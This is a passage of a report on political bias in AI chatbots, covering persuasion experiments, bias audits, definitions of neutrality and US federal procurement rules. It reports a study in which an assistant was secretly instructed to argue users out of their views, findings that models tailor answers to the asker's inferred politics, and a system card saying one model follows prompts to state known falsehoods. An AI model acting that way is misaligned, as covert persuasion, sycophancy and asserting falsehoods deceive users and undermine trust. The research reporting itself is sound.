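B is the average score in the three months before 30 November of the given year, and A is the average in the three months after. Liberal-leaning authors shifted 0.003 points to the left and conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 points to the right. The researchers call these shifts substantial because they would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. But the scale is two points wide, so the comparison mostly shows how tightly comments cluster around zero.

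The evidence that ChatGPT caused the shift is weak. The study has no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so any other difference between the two winters could have caused it. The researchers tried earlier release dates and found no similar shift, which counts against the November midterm elections as the cause. This test cannot rule out events in December, such as the referral of Donald Trump for prosecution.

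They also could not see who used ChatGPT, so they relied partly on a detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a comment. The average estimate was 28.6 percent, even though three of the four three-month periods were before ChatGPT's release. A detector that mislabels most human comments as machine text may still pick up changes in style, but its score is poor evidence that a particular comment came from a chatbot.

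How the researchers sorted commenters may matter more. They labelled people liberal or conservative by the comments they posted between June and 1 December 2021, which includes all of B₂₀₂₁. Some people were labelled liberal partly because they happened to use Democratic phrases that autumn. Their wording would later drift back to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the ChatGPT year, both periods came long after the labelling, so this drift would not occur.

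Suppose the liberals' usual score is −0.002, and chance pushed it to −0.005 while the researchers were labelling them. The formula then gives

(−0.002 − (−0.002)) − (−0.002 − (−0.005)) = −0.003

This is an apparent shift to the left of the size the study reports, although nobody has changed. Conservatives would appear to shift to the right in the same way. Chance also has more influence on the labels of people who post rarely, and the reported shift was concentrated among them. The researchers attribute this concentration to heavier use of ChatGPT. The example's numbers are invented, so they do not prove that the whole effect is an artefact, but the study's design provides no way to distinguish an artefact from a real shift. Labelling people only by their comments from before September 2021 would largely solve the problem.

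This flaw does not affect the fall in hostility, because the labels had nothing to do with tone. But the fall was small, and other differences between the two winters could explain it. The researchers caution that comments do not show what people believe. They think the shift came from replies that echoed the post they answered, a form of the sycophancy already seen in default assistants. Even if they are right, they have shown how people write with ChatGPT's help, not that anyone's beliefs hardened.

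### Persuading opponents and rallying supporters

The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is much stronger. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, Nature), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations took about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is four times the effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. About a third of the experiment's overall effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

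Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that a like-minded chatbot moved supporters less, strengthening their views of their preferred candidate only slightly. This is the effect that matters for entrenchment, but the rating scale may understate it. Someone who already rates a candidate at 98 out of 100 can move up by only two points, however much surer she becomes.

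The turnout figures have the same problem. Talking to their own candidate's chatbot rather than the opponent's raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about two points, but at least half had already put it at 100 percent. Among the rest, the difference was 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 for Trump supporters. Attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect. So a like-minded chatbot may make people more eager to act on their views, which is what a party would want from it. But the effect was inconsistent across countries. Lin and colleagues found no overall effect on supporters' turnout in Canada, and in Poland they found one for only one of the two candidates.

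Participants in these experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk politics with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

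Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

The covert assistant seldom had a chance to argue about basic income, which it raised in about 3.4 percent of conversations. The subject never came up for 40 percent of its users. This only partly explains its weaker effect, because even people who did receive an argument shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Its passages naming the policy were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. The open conversation also had the advantage of ending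 moments before the final questions. But even among people whose conversations had given the covert assistant an opening in the last 24 hours, its effect was less than a third as large as the open conversation's.

So a company that quietly slants its default assistant on one policy will probably change few minds. Velez and colleagues also found that users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased and less willing to recommend it.

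Most of these limits don't apply to a community chatbot. People come to it with questions about the subjects it exists to discuss, and it can answer at length from one side without hiding anything. That makes it more like the open conversation, except that the open conversation challenged people's beliefs, while a Catholic chatbot mostly tells Catholics what they already believe. The 21 points are therefore a better guide to what might happen when an outsider tries the chatbot, as Sanders's Brazilian programmer did, than to its effect on a regular user.

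### Chatbots that speak for the other side

A developer can also tailor a chatbot to represent the user's political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a chatbot prompted to answer as a typical member of the other party. Their five experiments involved 3,960 people.

Most people avoid such conversations with a real opponent. The researchers measured this reluctance by asking participants to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes and contemplating their own death for varying lengths of time. Participants found talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, compared with only 5.06 minutes for a chatbot.

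Talking to the chatbot made people like the other party more. Democrats who spent ten minutes talking with a Republican chatbot then rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point scale of warmth, compared with 17 for Democrats who had chatted about cats and dogs. People may have guessed that the researchers hoped for warmer ratings, but another experiment tested what people would choose to do. After a conversation with the chatbot, 67 percent chose to talk to a real opponent rather than spend three minutes contemplating death, compared with 61 percent in the comparison group.

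The chatbots were also inaccurate. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1 and real Republicans scored 3.7. Democrats' beliefs about Republicans still became more accurate, because they had imagined Republicans to be more hostile to the environment than the chatbot portrayed them. A chatbot that Republicans had built and checked might be more accurate, which gives a community a reason to let outsiders use its chatbot.

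The warmth did not last. In the largest follow-up, a gain of nearly 10 points shrank to about 1 point within a week, too little to distinguish from zero. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest repeating the conversations but have not tested whether repetition would make the effect build up.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's stated party independently of its opinions. They had 1,983 American adults talk briefly with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. They measured hostility as the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other.

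A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making them warmer towards opponents. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them cooler towards their own side. Both reductions are relative to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. A party or church might welcome the first effect but object to the second. Nearly all the effects had gone when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying.

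The agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party roughly resembles a community chatbot, so this experiment is one of the few direct tests of reinforcement. People who talked to it did not end up with more extreme opinions on their chosen issue than people whose chatbots disagreed with them. This is mild evidence against beliefs hardening quickly, though the conversations lasted at most four exchanges. Kim and colleagues used this group as their baseline, so their comparisons cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot made people more hostile than no conversation would have.

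### The missing long-term studies

None of these experiments followed people who use a community chatbot by choice for months or years. He, Horne and Nevo let people choose, but their experiment took about 20 minutes. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but assigned them an assistant that argued against them. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot that agreed with its users, but only for a single session.

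Catholics who install Magisterium AI were probably already more devout than those who don't, so comparing users with other people wouldn't show whether the chatbot hardens beliefs. A waiting list would allow a fairer comparison. The maker could randomly give half of the people who apply access at once and the other half after six months. Researchers could then compare how certain the two groups are of their beliefs, how they judge new evidence from each side and how they feel about outsiders. They would have to include people who stopped using the chatbot, since those who keep using it are likely to be the ones who agree with it most.

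Studies would also need to separate moral conviction from resistance to factual correction. A church may want its members to become surer that executions are wrong, and few people would call that damage, but becoming less willing to accept a correct figure about deterrence is different. A questionnaire that asked only how strongly people hold their views would count both as hardening.

Such a trial would have to be large. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison and could only just distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. Acutis AI's reported users number only about twice as many as the people in that comparison, so a maker of its size could detect only much larger effects. Magisterium AI has a far larger audience and might be able to recruit enough people.

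## How acceptable bias could be defined and measured

A trial with a waiting list could show how a chatbot affects its users' beliefs, but judging whether the chatbot itself is too biased requires first defining what kind of bias is acceptable and how much. Researchers and companies have proposed several definitions, each measured differently, and a chatbot can meet one definition but not another.

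### Scores on political quizzes

The oldest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz, as if it were a voter, and count it as unbiased if it scores in the middle. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 quizzes, repeating each quiz ten times per model, between December 2023 and January 2024. He asked every question in a fresh conversation, varied the neutral wording around it, and used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the quiz's permitted answers. Most models scored left of centre on most of the quizzes. On the Political Compass, they averaged -3.7 on economics and -4.2 on social questions, on scales from -10 to 10.

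The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of the same models as centrist. A quiz's author decides where the centre is, so a middling score shows only that a model's answers match the author's idea of the middle. In the discussion of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one participant asked whether a model with a perfect middle score would be neutral or would just favour centrism.

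Quiz scores can also hide refusals. In Rozado's study, about a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because it said it had no political preferences, and he then repeated the question up to ten times. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured avoidance separately from political lean and found that ordinary models often avoided political statements. A quiz can give the same score to a model that argues the liberal side every time and one that declines nine questions in ten and gives a liberal answer to the tenth, even though their users get different treatment.

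The score also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked some questions with no introduction and others after the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the equivalent for a progressive Democrat. For the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, they checked whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

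| Who seemed to be asking | Share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that when a quiz question doesn't identify the asker, models treat it as coming from someone who wants a liberal answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an asker identified as progressive and 19 percent for one identified as conservative. Quiz results therefore depend partly on who the model infers is asking.

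Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. Each of these introductions moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative one did, so the political lean does not disappear once the asker stops looking like a professor. The conservative introduction could also act as an instruction to answer like a Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift.

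They also found that the Political Compass is lopsided. Agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of its statements and the left-wing answer to only 20, so a model that tends to agree with statements will score too far to the right. Models score on the left despite this, which makes their left-wing scores more convincing. But a quiz score only measures how a model answers someone whose politics it doesn't know, and it may answer differently when it does know them.

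### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models with open-ended requests, which are closer to what people type. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. In the neutral prompt about the Mexican border, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the angry conservative one, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer.

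A GPT-5 model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The worst of those earlier models, o3, scored 0.138. Angry liberal prompts made the models' answers less balanced than angry conservative prompts did.

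OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones. Outsiders cannot check either number. OpenAI published sample prompts, descriptions of the five faults and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, which is enough to judge the definition of bias but not to repeat the test.

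Anthropic has published in full the test used in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the tested model refuses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96 percent, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent.

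Anyone can download the pairs and the grading instructions and run the test again. Anthropic uses Claude to grade its own models, but when GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude about 92 percent of the time. The choice of grader still affects the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Small technical choices also affect the scores. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, it changed how the grader handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older models moved slightly.

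Grok 4's high score for even-handedness in Anthropic's test doesn't contradict the Washington Post's finding that a later version, Grok 4.3, usually gave only one side, because the two tests measure different things. A model that writes a wholehearted essay for whichever side asks is even-handed across a pair of opposing requests, although neither reader sees the other side's case. Only 34 percent of Grok 4's answers in Anthropic's test acknowledged opposing arguments.

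### Left and right in Sweden

Both companies developed their tests around American politics, where two parties disagree about most things. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined six models before the Swedish election of September 2026, in which eight parliamentary parties competed. The researchers took 97 proposals from popular voting guides, which record every party's position, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks in Swedish, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. Another model classified every text, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from -2 (against the proposal) to 2 (for it). Human coders have not finished checking the classifications.

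One proposal was that Sweden introduce a third legal gender. The Left Party and the Greens strongly agree, as does the Centre Party, which stands for private enterprise and rural interests. The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, strongly disagree, as do the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Grok scored -0.46 on this proposal, and the other five models averaged 0.83. The five were therefore opposing Sweden's largest left-wing party, although an American would say they leaned left.

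Averaged over all the proposals, the six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but by margins too small to distinguish from chance. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's party. The measure would also place a model that always wrote balanced texts closest to the party with the mildest positions, even though the model favoured no party, because the guides code parties as -2, -1, 1 or 2 and never as 0. OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

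The wording of the tasks matters too. No model mostly opposed any of the proposals, although the proposals point in different political directions. This is probably because the "neutral" prompts were not very neutral; the researchers' example, for instance, asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts. Grok was more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public, deporting foreigners for minor offences and allowing life sentences for teenagers. A Swedish voter can learn more from these results than from a single left-right score.

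### Approval from both sides

A team at Berkeley dropped the single scale. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, its leader, Stray (2025), had called for a definition that people could apply, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* supplies one. The team reasons that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, so it defines an answer as neutral if both sides of the particular issue approve of it as much as possible and to a similar degree.

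For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval of one side and s₂(x, y) the approval of the other. The definition first discards any answer that another answer beats, which means that the other answer gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The answers that remain are called the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

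y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Suppose a model could give three answers about gun control.

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| B | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | none |

Answer C is eliminated because both sides prefer A. Supporters prefer B to A and opponents prefer A to B, so A and B are both on the frontier. A is the neutral answer because it has the smaller gap. Without the first step, C would be chosen, and a model could count as neutral by disappointing everyone equally, for instance by refusing to answer.

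To test the definition, the team recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues on which values divide the public. The questions came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Each participant gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The approval scores below run from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves), so 0.68 is an average rating, not the percentage who approved.

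| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.4's balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's gap was just as small, but both sides liked its answers less, and it reached the frontier on only one issue. The researchers asked only GPT-5.4 for balanced answers, and Grok might have done as well with the same instruction, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 is the more neutral model.

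On average, readers rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 points lower than an answer on their own side. That is encouraging for anyone who wants one assistant for everyone. But participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and someone who wants help with her own worry about immigration may be less patient with a paragraph presenting the other side's view.

The definition sets the sides separately for each issue, so it could work in Sweden, where Social Democrats would be counted on whichever side they took on each proposal. It would also help in the United States, where opinions on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the liberal-conservative divide in the Berkeley data.

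This definition of neutrality serves small communities less well. The researchers suggest choosing the sides an answer presents by a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With four sides, a group needs 25 percent of the population to be guaranteed a place. A church with 2 percent would need an answer with fifty sides, which would be too long for anyone to read. Such a church has a reason to want its own chatbot even if the shared assistant is neutral by this definition.

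### Three hard questions

Equal approval from both parties does not guarantee that an answer is true. Suppose a chatbot is asked a factual question, such as who won the American presidential election of 2020. 95 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve of an answer saying that Joe Biden won, while 60 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans approve of one saying only that the result is disputed. Neither answer has higher approval in both parties, but the evasive one has the smaller gap between them, so balanced approval selects it even though Biden won.

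The Berkeley team left purely factual questions out of its experiment and concedes that approval is "not synonymous with truth". It expects readers to give misleading arguments lower ratings, which would push answers towards accuracy, but it has not tested this. In the example, though, the people misled by the evasive answer are the ones who like it.

The other definitions don't measure accuracy. A quiz records opinions. Inaccuracy is not among OpenAI's five faults, and although Anthropic's guidelines require accuracy, none of its three scores measures it. The paired method could even lower an honest model's score. Some of Anthropic's requests are for research that supports a position, and the grader checks for similarly strong evidence in both answers. If one user asks for evidence of a stolen election and another for evidence of a fair one, an honest assistant will give the second user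 much more. Accuracy therefore needs its own test, which an answer should have to pass before anyone counts approval. However, Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies how users perceive bias, told the university's business school that people might see even a plain statement of facts as bias.

Whether abortion should be legal is a different kind of question, because informed people disagree about it on principle. A quiz handles it badly because it forces the model to choose a side, when the most useful answer may be to explain the main positions. The companies' tests and balanced approval all reward that explanation. But conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26 percent lower than their approval of the conservative one, the largest loss the Berkeley researchers report. They attribute such losses to readers who object to the answer including the other side at all. For someone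 who believes that abortion kills a child, it is wrong to present the opposing view as a reasonable option. Some participants also found it dehumanising when a model weighed moral problems as costs and benefits. A balanced answer may be the best that a shared assistant can do, but it won't satisfy these readers.

The last case is a doctrinal question to a Catholic parish's chatbot, such as whether Christ is really present in the bread and wine at Mass. The Catholic Church teaches that he is, and many Protestants regard the bread and wine as symbols. Choosing the answer that Catholics and Baptists together most approve of would favour one that described both views, but a woman preparing for her first communion wants to know what her Church teaches. Polling only Catholics would not fix this, because the Church does not settle doctrine by polling its members, and if many of them doubted this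 doctrine, the most popular answer might play it down.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not design their bias tests for chatbots that serve a particular community. OpenAI does not count one-sided coverage as a fault if the user asked for one side, and someone who opens a Catholic chatbot has arguably done so. Anthropic lets developers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage rules. Both companies allow a parish to build such a chatbot, but their tests don't measure whether the chatbot is good.

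### Standards for a chatbot that takes a side

A chatbot that openly takes a side should not be judged by whether each answer is balanced. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) lists eight ways to approximate neutrality, in single answers, in whole systems and across the ecosystem of systems. A Catholic chatbot could contribute to neutrality only across the ecosystem, as one of many systems with different views. The Berkeley team accepts that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. It notes that mediators with close ties to one party have sometimes helped settle conflicts, and suggests that people on all sides might come to trust an AI that openly takes a side.

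To earn that trust, a partisan chatbot would have to be as accurate as any other. A tester could ask the chatbot and its underlying model the same factual questions, count the errors, and note which side each error helps. A chatbot that makes ten errors is unreliable even if they help both sides equally. If nine of the ten help its own side, factual distortion is the more likely explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time.

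Makers cannot count on the underlying model to refuse instructions to state falsehoods. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, when that model judges the harm to be low, it is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert claims it knows to be false.

A chatbot can be fair to outsiders while rejecting their views. Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A Catholic parish chatbot could take the same test by explaining why Baptists regard the bread and wine as symbols, with Baptists judging the explanation. Catholics should not be the judges, because people are poor at noticing unfairness that suits them. In the Berkeley experiment, participants rated answers from their own side about as fair as balanced ones,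 with a difference of 2 percent or less.

Disclosure has to be specific to be useful. A maker could publish the system prompt, the list of documents, the name of the underlying model and a description of any fine-tuning. Gab's description of Arya as "built with Christian values" would not be enough. Outsiders can easily check whether a maker has published this information but not whether it is complete, so they would still need to test the chatbot's answers. Disclosure does not excuse false statements. A user who knows that a chatbot is conservative can allow for its views on tax, but she can't correct a wrong unemployment figure unless she already knows the right one.

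A chatbot presented as drawing on certain sources should also represent them accurately. To test this, a checker would read the passages cited in a sample of its answers and judge whether they support what the chatbot wrote. Truth Search would have failed this test when it cited articles unrelated to the question. For a church's chatbot, the checker should also judge whether it distinguishes binding teaching from a theologian's opinion, which the National Catholic Reporter said Magisterium AI failed to do.

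Faithfulness and accuracy can conflict. Some churches teach that the Earth is a few thousand years old, and a chatbot faithful to their documents would state this as fact. It could satisfy both standards by saying that the church teaches this and that geologists date the Earth to about 4.5 billion years. A church might want the geologists' date removed. The chatbot would then still be faithful to its sources, but it would mislead anyone who asked it for help with a geology exam, so accuracy should take priority on questions of fact.

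## Who gets to decide what bias is acceptable

A rule that chatbots must put accuracy first on questions of fact has no effect if a chatbot's maker rejects it and nobody can overrule the maker. Developers, governments, community leaders, users, panels of the public and outside evaluators all have some claim to decide what bias is acceptable, and each already has part of that power.

### Developers

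The companies that build the large models have the most direct control, because churches and political parties nearly always build their chatbots on those models. A parish that uses an OpenAI model, for example, starts with OpenAI's rules on political topics already in place. A developer can also turn a customer away or change its model overnight, as Musk did when he disliked one of Grok's answers. A company that releases its model's weights gives up most of this control, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

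Developers know their models best and can correct a fault for all users at once. But they answer to owners and customers, not to the public. Newspaper editors aren't elected either, but ChatGPT reaches far more people than any American newspaper. Developers also don't share a standard for acceptable bias. If building a chatbot entitles a company to decide how biased it may be, Gab has as much right to decide for Arya as OpenAI has for ChatGPT.

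### The state as a buyer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), this was the first time the US government had explicitly tried to shape AI's ideological behaviour.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets two principles for the models agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity,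 equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Trump also told his budget office to let vendors satisfy this requirement by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt. On a generous reading, an agency could buy an openly conservative or progressive model if the vendor disclosed the slant.

The government's stated reason for the order is reliability. According to the order, Americans will depend on AI to learn and to follow the news, and social agendas built into it distort its answers. The order's examples include one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

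On 11 December 2025, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent agencies instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every new request for bids on a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them.

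Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- instructions and other help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

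Vought's memorandum set no limit on how far a model may lean and prescribed no test to measure it. Lawfare criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient on existing contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) fills some of these gaps with a ready-made contract clause. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias, using pairs of opposing prompts like Anthropic's where feasible. It must also confirm every year that the system still complies, and correct systematic bias at its own expense. If the contractor misses a correction deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure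 in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

This is stricter than the order, which forbids only partisan judgments that developers encode on purpose. The department's contractors must also deal with bias that the model absorbed from its training text. Read literally, the clause protects every viewpoint, so a model that denied that vaccines cause autism would be disadvantaging a protected viewpoint. Officials would presumably put truth-seeking first, but the clause does not rank the two principles. For now, the department has exempted its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

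### Whose bias the order names

Critics object that the order is itself partisan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Jewish World Review that it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The order's list of unwanted concepts includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, confirmed that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) concludes that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology.

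The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees with the order's critics. In *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that perfect neutrality is impossible, but that a model can avoid taking firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues, or at least tell the user when it takes one. He thinks a government may reasonably prefer such a model. He also calls the order's mention of DEI gratuitous and notes that it does not mention Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The critics are right that the order's examples are all of left-wing bias, but its rules would also exclude a model with a hidden right-wing slant, as Rozenshtein says, provided officials enforce them evenly.

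Later documents are less explicit about their political targets. Vought repeated the neutrality principle but dropped the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that "woke" appeared only in the title of Trump's order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, made a similar change. Its March 2026 draft clause named DEI, while its June draft omitted the name but tightened the duty, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The June version barred vendors from embedding partisan judgments through fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026), which are the main methods of making a community chatbot.

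Technology companies complained, and GSA removed the ban from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. But the government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language. They may adapt it to each purchase but must comply with the White House's directives, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

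*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, greeted GSA's changes with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could declare some content ideological as a way of refusing to work with a company. A vague standard gives more discretion to the officials who apply it, and they work for a president who is a party to some of the disputes. For example, a truth-seeking model has to answer that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, a subject that the government's own assistant soon began to avoid.

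None of these rules covers a chatbot that a church or party buys for its own members. Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate private models. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) raises the possibility that the order could still affect them, because developers want federal customers and may not want to maintain a separate model for them.

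That possibility is also the best legal argument against the order. Rozenshtein starts from *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services while refusing to fund those that discussed abortion. The government may choose what it buys, but it may not use its money to control what contractors say elsewhere. The Court struck down a rule on those grounds that made groups fighting HIV pledge to oppose prostitution. If a developer had to change its public model to win a federal contract, the order might violate that limit. Rozenshtein thinks it probably doesn't, because a developer can fine-tune a separate version for the government or disclose its judgments.

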